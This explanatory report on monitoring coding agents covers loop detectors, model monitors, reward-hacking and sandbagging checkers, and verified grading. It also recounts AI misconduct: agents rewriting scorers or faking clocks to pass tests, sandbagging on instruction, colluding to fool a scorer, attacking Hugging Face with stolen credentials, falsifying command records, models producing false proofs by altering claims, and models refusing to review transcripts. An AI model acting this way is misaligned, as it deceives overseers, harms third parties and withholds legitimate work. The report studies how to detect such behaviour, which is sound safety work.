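These patterns are easy to get wrong, and a deterministic check that uses a bad pattern can be consistently wrong. In one sequence of tasks, TokenEconomizer learned that agents should test SymPy, a mathematics library, with pytest. The environment didn't have pytest, so every attempt to use it failed. But the confirming pattern matched only the text of the command, not its result, so the failed attempts counted as evidence for the rule. The system retired the rule only after giving the bad advice to an agent, whose next error matched the contradicting pattern.

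One way to check rules that need judgement is to ask a model one narrow question at a time. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AgentScope that does this. A model first helps to annotate each step with its purpose, instructions and outcome. Separate checks then look for ten kinds of fault, including loops, stopping too early and "instruction unfollowing", which would cover a broken convention. Each check receives only the steps it needs. A final stage chooses the fault that best explains the failure.

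The researchers tested AgentScope on 303 runs into which they had inserted faults. It named the right kind of fault in 42% to 46% of them, compared with 18% to 21% for a single model that read the whole transcript with the same list of faults. These figures combine all ten kinds of fault, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model would detect broken conventions. AgentScope failed to identify more than half of the faults, even though they were serious enough to make the task fail. A missing changelog entry doesn't make the task fail, so a checker has less evidence of it.

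AgentScope is also slow. With GPT-4o, it took about 25 seconds on a four-step run and 750 seconds on a 120-step run, which required 242 model calls. The check for loops took the longest because it uses a model to compare many pairs of segments. A graph can find exact repeats in milliseconds, so a model is worth using only for loops in which the agent keeps rewording the same failed idea.

### Who decides that the agent is stuck

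Most runs that repeat an error recover, so Li and colleagues use ordinary code to flag suspicious runs and a model to decide whether the agent is really stuck. After each tool call, the code checks for a repeated error, a high density of errors, or a run that has exceeded its budget of turns. The budget is 1.25 times the 90th percentile of turns in successful runs in the same repository, so the limit varies by repository.

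If one of these signs appears, a model receives a short digest containing the agent's last 24 actions, the names of edited files, the error messages, and counts of events such as edits and test runs. The digest leaves out the task and the contents of the files. The model judges whether the agent is repeating itself without progress, with instructions not to answer "stuck" if there is any sign of progress. The harness intervenes only if the model answers "stuck" with a confidence of at least 0.7.

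The model also writes the first intervention, a message of two to four sentences that names the repeated pattern and proposes a different next step. If the pattern returns and the model again finds the agent stuck, the harness ends the run. When the model finds that the agent is making progress, the harness waits longer before asking the model again. A separate rule can end a run without the model's agreement, but only if the run has reached 2.5 times the budget and shows repeated edits, many errors and a recurring failure.

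In one run on Sphinx, a documentation tool, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test. The judge classified the agent as stuck, with a confidence of 0.72. After receiving the message, the agent read the existing tests, ran them and finished in 31 turns, while an unmonitored run on the same task took 42.

Across 277 tasks, this guard on its own cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8, even after counting the cost of the judge. The share of tasks solved rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus, so the guard saves money but has no clear effect on success. The drop with Opus could mean that the guard sometimes stops runs that would have recovered.

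The judge here is the same model as the worker. Judging takes little compute because the digest is short and the code calls the judge only about 11 to 13 times in a sequence of roughly 46 tasks. A smaller model might also work, since the digest contains almost no code to understand, but the experiments don't test this.

In LivePlan, code alone decides whether a run has gone wrong, and a model only recommends what to do next. Liu and colleagues don't let a model judge the whole run, mainly because a model asked to diagnose and correct a run tends to find something to correct. In their example, GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed a run that had fixed the bug and wrote a new plan that relied on a file that didn't exist. On the next attempt, the agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and gave up without a patch.

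A checking model that reads the transcript only every few steps, to save money, may also give its advice too late. In another example, a model that gave advice every five steps told the agent to keep exploring at step 10, when the agent already had the faulty code in view. By the time the model suggested a fix at step 15, the agent had decided to finish. Checking models may also give different verdicts on the same transcript, which adds to the variation in the agent's own behaviour.

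AgentScope's results partly support this case. When GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 read a whole transcript at once, it identified the exact step where the inserted fault occurred only 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% for AgentScope's separate checks. But Bi and colleagues built that test set themselves. On a set of generally shorter runs from other researchers, GPT-5.1 found the step 21% to 24% of the time in a single reading, close to AgentScope's 25%. Neither model is recent, so current ones may do better on long transcripts too.

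LivePlan's own experiment tests the argument more directly. It compares three kinds of monitor on SWE-bench Pro, and the figures are the share of tasks solved:

| Worker | No monitor | Code with fixed messages | Model every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

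Across the three workers, the model that gave advice every five steps turned 99 failures into successes, slightly more than LivePlan's 92. But it also turned 44 successes into failures, compared with 11 for LivePlan. LivePlan did better overall because it caused fewer new failures, which fits the complaint that a model will correct runs that were going well.

However, LivePlan is not very selective about which runs it interrupts. It called on its advisor in 94% of the runs by DeepSeek and Gemini and in 83% of those by MiniMax, many of which would have succeeded anyway. It would therefore have the same weakness as the state machine if it were used to detect failing runs. This matters less for LivePlan because a false alarm usually adds only a few sentences of advice. It also interrupted each run less often, between 1.5 and 3 times on average, compared with 3.3 to 7.4 for the model on a fixed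 schedule.

Some of the differences in the table may also be due to luck, since an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The researchers repeated the unmonitored runs and kept the 669 cases where both attempts had the same outcome. The workers solved 187 of these without a monitor, 219 with advice every five steps and 232 with LivePlan. Advice still clearly helps, but LivePlan's lead over the fixed schedule shrinks to 13 tasks. This selection understates the benefit of every monitor, because it removes the borderline tasks where advice is most likely to help.

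Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) object in *Cadence* that fixed rules can't detect errors of reasoning. They ran LivePlan on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, and 152 failed. In 35 of those, no rule fired. The agents had changed the wrong part of the code, written faulty logic in the right part, or fixed only some of the problem. The transcript of such a failure can look orderly, with a search, an edit and a test in the expected sequence.

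Their monitor, Cadence, has a model read the agent's recent steps and proposed next action. The model either lets the action go ahead with some advice or discards it. The first reading comes after five steps. Each time the model lets an action through, the gap before the next reading grows by two steps, up to 20. When it discards an action, the gap returns to five.

In one successful case, Cadence's model caught a mistake that no rule about loops or phases would have caught. The agent was fixing a Django bug in which a deleted object kept its database identifier. Django has two routes for deleting objects, and the agent had added its fix to the wrong one. When the agent tried to submit, the model blocked the submission with an instruction to change the other route.

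With the mini-swe-agent harness, Cadence raised the share of tasks solved from 17.0% to 42.3%. LivePlan reached 26.7%, and a model giving advice every five steps reached 34.0%. With another harness, Moatless, Cadence solved 39.7% and LivePlan 35.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The harnesses probably explain much of LivePlan's uneven performance, because a rule-based monitor like LivePlan has to recognise what the agent is doing. Moatless gives the agent 11 tools with defined functions, which code can easily sort into phases, while agents in mini-swe-agent write everything as shell commands.

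In 117 of the 152 failures, a rule fired and the agent failed anyway. Fixing problems was therefore a bigger obstacle than noticing them, which also makes the 35 silent failures less damaging to LivePlan.

A larger problem with using either result as evidence about cheap checkers is that both relied on a model stronger than the worker. Cadence's main test used GPT-5.2 to monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model, and in the Django case the monitor supplied the key to the fix. Some of the gain must come from having a stronger model do part of the work. When the worker was GPT-5-mini, which solved 48.3% of tasks alone, Cadence added only 4.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-5-mini's shorter runs, which give the monitor fewer chances to intervene. In LivePlan, only the code is cheap. Its advisors were deliberately stronger than its workers, because its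 developers believe an equally capable advisor would have nothing to add.

### Correcting the agent

The simplest correction is a fixed message. In the first experiment with live Graphectory monitoring, code checked every step for loops, skipped phases and long periods in one phase. When the code found a loop or a skipped phase, the harness removed the offending step from the transcript and sent the agent a standard message, such as an instruction to summarise the failure and choose "one decisive next step". If the agent had only spent a long time in one phase, the harness kept the step and added a suggestion. No other model was involved, and each check took less than 10 milliseconds.

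The researchers tried this on 86 task runs that had repeatedly shown problems. All of them had contained loops, but with monitoring at most 9% did, depending on the model. Part of that drop comes from the method itself, because steps the harness removes can't appear in the final count. The share of runs with skipped or misordered phases also fell, from 37–74% to 9–18%. The researchers suspect this fault persists more often because an agent that believes its fix is right may submit it untested even after a reminder.

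The share of tasks solved rose by between 6.9 and 23.5 percentage points. The groups were small, so this amounts to about ten more tasks solved, up from roughly 9 to 19. The comparison also favours the monitor, because an unmonitored task counted as solved only if the agent solved it in every repeated run that had shown the problem, while a monitored task needed only one successful run. The true gain is therefore probably smaller, though even a modest gain is worthwhile when the check costs nothing.

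Advice written for the particular task works better than a fixed message. On the 669 tasks with stable outcomes, the agent solved 187 with no monitor, 196 when LivePlan's rules sent fixed messages, and 232 when a model wrote the advice. That model receives the bug report, the steps since the last intervention and the fixed message for the fault the rules detected. It recommends only the next step, because a weaker agent tends to follow a detailed plan even when the plan is wrong.

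Monitors also differ in when they block an action. LivePlan blocks skipped phases and tight loops, but it lets the agent continue when it has spent seven or more steps in one phase, because a hard bug may require that many. After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the next action through so a mistaken rule can't block the agent forever.

Cadence provides the best evidence that blocking matters. It solved 42.3% of tasks when its model could choose between advising and blocking, 38.0% when it always blocked, and 35.0% when it could only advise. Its flexible schedule mattered less, since it still solved 42.0% with the same choice of interventions and a fixed reading every five steps, though it used about 17% more tokens. A team building such a monitor would gain more from letting it discard bad steps than from giving it a flexible schedule.

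Good advice often fails because the agent doesn't carry it out. Wang and colleagues examined 284 of Cadence's failures and traced 39% to agents that accepted sound guidance but completed only part of it. In about half of the failures, the monitor misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor guidance about a problem it had correctly identified. LivePlan's advisor correctly listed all five parts of the fix for a bug in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, but the agent later reversed one and submitted an incomplete change. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a checklist of the issues a monitor has raised and blocking submission until the agent has dealt with all of them. LivePlan's developers would rather train agents to follow advice.

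LivePlan's advisor cost only one to six cents per task, but its effect on the total bill depended on the worker. For DeepSeek on SWE-bench Pro, the average cost tripled from 5 to 15 cents, largely because the agent stopped taking shortcuts and its runs grew from 16 steps to 30. For MiniMax, the average cost stayed at 24 cents. Cadence reduced the tokens used per task from 1.42 million to 1.03 million with mini-swe-agent but raised them from 0.32 million to 0.48 million with Moatless. Those totals count the monitor's tokens and the worker's equally, so they understate the cost of a monitor that runs on a more expensive model.

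## How accurately weaker models judge the work of stronger agents

Cadence and LivePlan relied on advisors stronger than their workers. But a team whose worker is the best model available has to use an equal or weaker model as the checker. To measure how accurate such a checker is, researchers need transcripts in which people have identified the bad behaviour.

### Checkers tested on labelled transcripts

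METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour that could distort a test of the model's abilities. METR presumes the rest are harmless but expects to be wrong about roughly 6% of them, so it tests checkers only on the reviewed transcripts.

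The MALT dataset concentrates on reward hacking and sandbagging. In one case of reward hacking, an agent had to make a training script run faster, but it skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model as the result. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill from testers. In one transcript, an agent reasons about how to pass for a weaker model and lists methods such as showing confusion and making errors.

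METR's checker is an ordinary model with a simple prompt. The harness splits the transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages in each, so that every chunk includes the task. The model returns a score from 0 to 10 with a reason, and METR flags the runs that score above a threshold. METR reports results at a 5% false alarm rate because it estimated that its staff could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best checkers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. GPT-5 did best overall. Claude models did rather poorly, perhaps because METR used the same prompt for every model.

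A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They kept GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano from METR's list and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest checkers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of the reward hacking and that detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%.

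GPT-5's own score also improved, which newer models can't explain. Chance may explain some of the improvement, since MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so a rate of 87% could be off by six or seven points in either direction. The two teams may also have used different transcripts, because METR released only 7,179 of them to the public. The sandbagging result barely changed, although GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-5. This suggests some of the missed cases contain too little evidence of sandbagging for any reader to catch them.

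Small checkers are good enough to catch blatant reward hacking. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solved programming contest problems. It noticed that its code shared a library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission passed. It wrote in its reasoning that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct". Every model that Hall and Thompson tested, including GPT-5 nano, flagged this run. Across all the reward hacking, though, METR found that the best checker gave a bad run a higher suspicion score than a harmless one 96% of the time, while the figure for the small model o4-mini was somewhere between 79% and 89%.

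### What the checkers missed

One of the tricks o4-mini missed was easy to spot. An agent had to speed up code that runs on a graphics chip. It replaced Python's clock with one that ran a thousand times slower, so the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described this as a way to "shrink the notion of time seen by the scorer". o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

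In an evaluation of GPT-5, METR's checkers also missed several obvious cases that METR later found by other means. METR expects better prompts, extra training and stronger models to fix much of this. A script that searched for changes to the clock would have caught the graphics case at no cost, but only if someone had thought beforehand to look for them.

Most checkers also rarely give a score between the extremes of 0 and 10, and GPT-5 is only somewhat better. When a checker nearly always answers 0 or 10, its user has little room to adjust the balance between detection and false alarms.

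The newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a reworded prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A harness that calls such a model needs a rule for what to do when it returns no verdict.

The published detection rates may also overstate how often checkers catch reward hacking in general. METR found its examples by looking for strange scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using models to help. An agent that cheats without saying so and gets a plausible score is less likely to be in the set, and is probably also harder for a checker to catch.

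### Sandbagging on instruction

The sandbagging results need more caution, because METR found no deliberate sandbagging in its ordinary runs and had to create most of the cases. The closest natural examples were 32 runs in which an agent gave up early. In one, the agent reported "extensive efforts" and said the task was out of reach after using half its budget, although other models and people had completed it. That run may have been sandbagging or just a poor attempt.

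METR therefore told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, for example by making deliberate mistakes, withholding an answer it had found or refusing tasks on certain subjects. It also told the model to keep this out of its code and visible answers. But the model's reasoning often mentioned the instructions, which would have made the checker's job trivial, so METR had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, edit the reasoning. In one passage, it changed "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task" and left the rest the same.

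The edited transcript no longer shows that somebody ordered the sabotage, but the agent still states its intent plainly. The detection rate of about 80% therefore largely measures how often a checker notices that statement. When METR hid the agent's reasoning from its checkers, they caught less of the sandbagging, but their results on reward hacking hardly changed. Reward hacking usually has to appear in the agent's code, whereas sandbagging may leave no evidence except a wrong answer.

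METR also rewrote the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages, which made little difference to detection. But the rewritten versions still expressed the same thoughts, so they don't show how detection would change if a model kept its intention out of its reasoning altogether. All the cases came from one worker model. METR advises against relying on transcript checks to catch sandbagging, since a capable sandbagger could look just like a weaker model.

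Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested that possibility. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to work out which ones but could not do so reliably. Methods that used only the models' outputs failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. For now, Taylor, Black and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they have detected any.

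Much of this evidence also comes from older agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in newer models.

### When bad runs are rare

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if bad runs are uncommon. Suppose a company checks 100,000 agent runs, of which 1% are bad, and the checker flags 95% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. It flags 950 of the 1,000 bad runs and 4,950 of the 99,000 good runs, so only about one in six of its 5,900 flags is correct. If a person needs 15 minutes to judge each flagged run, reviewing them all takes 1,475 hours, including more than 1,200 spent on good runs.

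Here is the same checker at three rates of bad runs:

| Bad runs | Caught | Good runs flagged | All runs flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 14.0% | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 5.9% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 5.1% | 2% |

A company can't use MALT to work out which row applies to it. METR included many transcripts because they looked suspicious or because it had told the agent to misbehave, and it warns that the frequencies in the dataset don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

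If 1% of runs are bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2%, with no loss of detection, for five in six flags to be correct. METR considers its checkers useful when people have time to read some false alarms, but sees a lot of room for improvement when very few are acceptable.

The same checker can still give a good estimate of how common bad runs are. If the company knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

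share of bad runs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example this is (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%), which gives the correct answer of 1%. The calculation needs only the totals, so nobody has to know which flags are real. However, the result is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the false alarm rate is really 6%, the checker flags 6.89% of the runs, and a company that still assumes 5% will conclude that 2.1% are bad, about twice the true figure.

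A safer method is to have people read a random sample of the flagged runs. In a sample of 300, they would find about 48 bad runs, and the company could estimate that between 700 and 1,200 of its 5,900 flags are correct. If they instead read 300 runs chosen at random from all 100,000, they would find about three bad ones, too few for a useful estimate. Reading flagged runs is therefore far more informative, even though most of the flags are wrong. The estimate still leaves out any kind of bad behaviour that the checker never flags.

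In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour, with a definition, a decision procedure, worked examples and a threshold for calling a case severe. The researchers revised the rubrics by hand after trying them on 100 random runs, and compared the results with a small set of human-labelled transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the severe cases with instructions to be sceptical.

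A gate can't average out its errors this way, because it has to decide on each run. With the checker in the example, it would stop 4,950 good runs and let 50 bad ones through, and any of those 50 might delete a production database. Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that current checkers are extremely useful for measuring how common misbehaviour is but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. A team can stop fewer good runs by sending the cheap checker's flags to a more expensive one, but this doesn't catch the bad runs that the first checker passed.

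### The Hugging Face investigation

Sometimes a team needs more than a score for each run, because it has to work out what a group of agents did. METR had to do this in summer 2026, after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

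METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and a third investigator from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The material consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens.

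The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its agents managed trees of other agents. Others checked every part of every transcript for one kind of behaviour at a time, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, in twelve searches over the full set. For each relevant passage, the model wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The investigation used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI first had to switch off the safety filters that had been interfering with the analysis of hacking, and it also had to raise the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

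This shifted the bottleneck to reading the analysis agents' output, which ran to well over a thousand pages. It was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several searches. They checked samples by hand, but interpreting a message or a line of reasoning required a lot of context, so in practice they often had to trust the agents.

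Some of the errors they did find were ordinary. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that searched freely for interesting events made many false claims, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

Another error came from the analysis agents' tendency to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board", which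 was actually the message board where the attackers were coordinating.

The investigators had no evidence that either agent had misled them on purpose, but they could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, though about 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model. A later section covers whether a checker is too lenient towards its own model.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Some attackers had learned to run one command while the record showed another. An early search for deception missed this. A later search for tampering led the team to at least 96 cases, in about 7% of the transcripts, but it still missed some, including tampering by the agent that had started the message board. The known cases were small experiments and easy to spot once someone looked. Even so, they show that a worker must not be able to alter the transcript that its checker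 reads.

The analysis agents did better on questions with testable answers. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so an agent wrote a script that estimated the times from moments when an attacker happened to see a clock. The team tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI then supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The agents also traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that sent them, which helped show that few relevant transcripts were missing.

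METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. It also says the investigation could not have been done in six days without the agents.

### Verdicts that come with a proof

The investigators could trust the reconstructed times because they could test them. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) applies the same idea to judging code, accepting a model's verdict only if it comes with a proof that ordinary software can check. The test set has 206 short Python programs, half correct and half with a bug. Each comes with a precisely stated condition that its result must satisfy.

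When GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each program met the statement only by reading it, it caught 101 of the 103 buggy programs (98%) but also rejected 56 of the 103 correct ones (54%). It made these errors even though it is a strong model and the programs had a median length of seven lines. Some of the rejections may be defensible, because Lahiri treats a program as correct if it meets the statement on every reasonable input, and a strict judge could object to an unusual input that the documentation doesn't exclude.

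In the alternative, the model works in Dafny, a language whose software can check mathematical proofs about code. It first writes down what the Python library functions do and which inputs are allowed, then translates the program into Dafny. It receives the statement to prove only after this, and scripts stop it from changing the earlier parts while it looks for a proof. To show that a program is wrong, it has to propose an input and prove that the result violates the statement. If it finds no proof either way, it gives no verdict. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 118 of those verdicts were correct.

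The order of the steps matters a lot. Without these restrictions, the model "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In most of the false proofs it had rewritten the program, and in most of the remaining false proofs it had restated what it was supposed to prove. The proof checker made no errors, but the false proofs it accepted were proofs of something other than the original claim.

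Three less capable models did much worse with the same procedure:

| Model | Correct programs proved correct | Buggy programs "proved" correct | Buggy programs proved wrong | Correct programs "proved" wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 5 | 47 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56 | 38 | 34 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 12 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

(Each column is out of 103, except that Sonnet's run on the last two stopped three programs short of the full 206.)

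GPT-5 mini often reaches a verdict, but it would approve more than a third of the buggy programs, each with a valid proof attached. Most of Claude Haiku's translations failed the automatic checks before it could attempt a proof, so it gave only 20 verdicts, 18 of which were right. Haiku's failures would be easier for a team to handle, because the team would know which programs still need a better checker.

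Weaker models fell further behind stronger ones at proving programs correct than at proving them wrong. Sonnet found almost as many bugs as GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer false positives. This fits OpenAI's point that a single well-chosen test can prove a program wrong, while proving it correct means accounting for every input.

The proofs depend on the translation, and even the strongest model sometimes got the translation wrong. One buggy program was supposed to return the largest number in a list but returned that number plus one. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its definition of Python's `max` function, it copied the program's loop, including the bug. The program then matched the definition, so the proof succeeded. A checker that takes its standard from the worker's output can't find the worker's mistake, however rigorous the rest of the check is.

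These figures show that a formal proof can't make up for a weak model when that model also decides what the proof is about. They don't measure how well GPT-5 mini or Haiku would do as ordinary judges, because translating a program and proving things about it is harder than giving an opinion on it.

### Weaker models that strengthen a grader

A weaker model can be more useful if it improves an automatic check before the stronger agent starts work. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used smaller OpenAI models to repair graders, the programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task.

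The process first moves the grader into a separate sandbox, where the agent can't edit it. One copy of the weaker model, the attacker, then tries to get a passing grade without doing the task. If it succeeds, another copy proposes a repair. The repair has to pass a review, and the repaired grader must still accept solutions already known to be legitimate. A fresh agent that has seen neither the grader nor a solution must also be able to complete the task. The attacker then tries again on the repaired version, and this repeats until the attacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out.

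One of the tasks was a bug in astropy, though not the one followed in earlier sections. The separate sandbox didn't protect this task's grader at first, because the harness copied the whole project folder across for grading, including any tests the agent had replaced. The loop's first repair was to copy only the file that should contain the fix.

After such repairs, stronger models from three companies cheated successfully much less often and still solved the tasks honestly at about the same rate. More rounds of attack and repair brought further improvement. But when the stronger models could read the grader's code, they still found a way to cheat in a large share of their attempts.

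Unlike MALT's checkers, the weaker model here can read the grader's code, try many attacks, and run each one to see whether it passes. It also doesn't have to understand a stronger agent's transcript. A model still has to judge whether a passing attempt was a cheat or an honest solution, but most of the extra computation goes into searching for attacks, and the grader can confirm which ones pass. The finished grader is a deterministic check, so it adds no model calls when the stronger agent runs. The method only works for tasks that code can grade, so it can't determine, for example, whether a maintainer would want the change.

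## Deciding when the cheap check is enough

Because a cheap checker makes too many mistakes to decide every case and an expensive one costs too much to run on all of them, a team can run the cheap check first and the expensive one only when the cheap checker's confidence is low. The expensive check might be a stronger model, a full test run or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) used a series of model judges, passing a case to a stronger judge when the weaker one's confidence was low. The combination often agreed with people more reliably than the strongest judge did alone.

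### Accept, reject or defer

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when to make that switch. The cheap checker gives each output a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the output is more likely to be right. The harness accepts outputs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and defers the rest to the expensive check, which makes the final decision. Three rates describe the result:

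- The wrong acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the harness accepts on the cheap score alone.
- The wrong rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects on the cheap score alone.
- The deferral rate is the share of all outputs that it sends to the expensive check.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 bug fixes, of which 200 are wrong:

| Decision on the cheap score | Right fixes | Wrong fixes | Total |
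|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| Reject | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Defer | 99 | 51 | 150 |

The cheap check accepts 14 of the 200 wrong fixes (7%), rejects 15 of the 800 good ones (about 2%), and defers 15% of all fixes to the expensive check. If a cheap check costs $0.02 and an expensive one $1, the total is $20 + $150 = $170, which is $830 less than running the expensive check on everything. If redoing each rejected good fix costs $4, the team comes out ahead as long as the accepted wrong fixes do less than $55 of damage each on average.

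### Why the best rule has two thresholds

Suppose a wrong fix does $20 of damage and rejecting a right one loses $4. If a fix has a 90% chance of being right, accepting it costs $2 on average (10% of $20) and rejecting it costs $3.60 (90% of $4), so the $1 check is the cheapest choice. The check isn't worth $1 if the chance is 97%, when accepting costs $0.60, or 10%, when rejecting costs $0.40.

As the chance of being right goes up, the expected cost of accepting falls and that of rejecting rises, while the price of the expensive check stays the same. Deferring can therefore be the best choice only in the middle. With these prices, the team should accept above 95%, reject below 25%, and defer in between. If the expensive check cost more than $3.33, it would never be worth using, and the team would need only one threshold, at 83%.

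Kiyani and colleagues prove that a rule of this form is optimal for any weighting of the three rates. They assume that the score is a true probability, so that outputs with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

### Calibration and sharpness

A checker whose scores match the real frequencies in this way is calibrated. A checker is sharp if most of its scores are close to 0 or 1. Suppose the checker in the example gave the accepted fixes a score of 0.98, the deferred ones 0.66 and the rejected ones 0.10. It would be both exactly calibrated and sharp. To show why a checker needs both properties, the table compares this one with two others on the same 1,000 fixes, using the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.25. The total cost includes the checks, the damage from wrong fixes and the work of redoing good ones.

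| Checker | Deferred | Wrong fixes accepted | Good fixes rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated and sharp | 150 | 14 | 15 | $510 |
| Calibrated only: scores every fix 0.80 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $1,020 |
| Sharp only: scores 900 fixes 0.99 (150 wrong) and 100 fixes 0.01 (50 wrong) | 0 | 150 | 50 | $3,220 |

The checker that scores every fix 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the fixes are right, but it doesn't help the team decide which fixes to send to the expensive check. Using the overconfident checker is much worse than sending every fix to the expensive check.

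The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that it is calculated by grouping outputs by score, finding the gap between the average score and the share that were right in each group, and averaging the gaps. The error is 0.19 for the overconfident checker and zero for the other two, so it can't distinguish the useful checker from the useless one that always answers 0.80. The Brier score can distinguish them. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.06 for the useful checker, 0.16 for the useless one and 0.20 for the overconfident one.

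A team can repair calibration by checking a sample and relabelling the scores, but this doesn't make the checker any better at telling right from wrong. For the overconfident checker, 0.99 would become 0.83 and 0.01 would become 0.50. Both fall between the thresholds, so every fix would go to the expensive check. Relabelling would stop the checker's overconfidence from doing harm, but it wouldn't save any money.

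Language models often need recalibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence in their own actions consistently exceeded their success rate, though it was still useful for ranking those actions. A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which asked 15 models 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones.

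Letting a checker defer uncertain cases doesn't solve the problem of knowing when its check is enough. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) let a checker accept, reject or defer an agent's steps before they ran. When the checker judged steps in groups of eight, holding up every deferred group would have stalled 61% of the good groups but only 38% of the bad ones.

Kiyani and colleagues measured calibration and sharpness in DeepSeek-Chat when it scored GPT-4o-mini's answers to problems in the MATH benchmark. On easy problems, right answers scored 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.33. On the hardest, the averages were 0.64 and 0.26, and far more scores fell in the middle. The easy scores were sharp but not especially well calibrated. Since 92% of the easy answers were right, a checker that always answered 0.92 would have had a slightly better Brier score (0.07 against 0.09), even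 though it couldn't have told right answers from wrong ones. Teams should therefore test a checker by the errors and deferrals it produces at the thresholds they plan to use.

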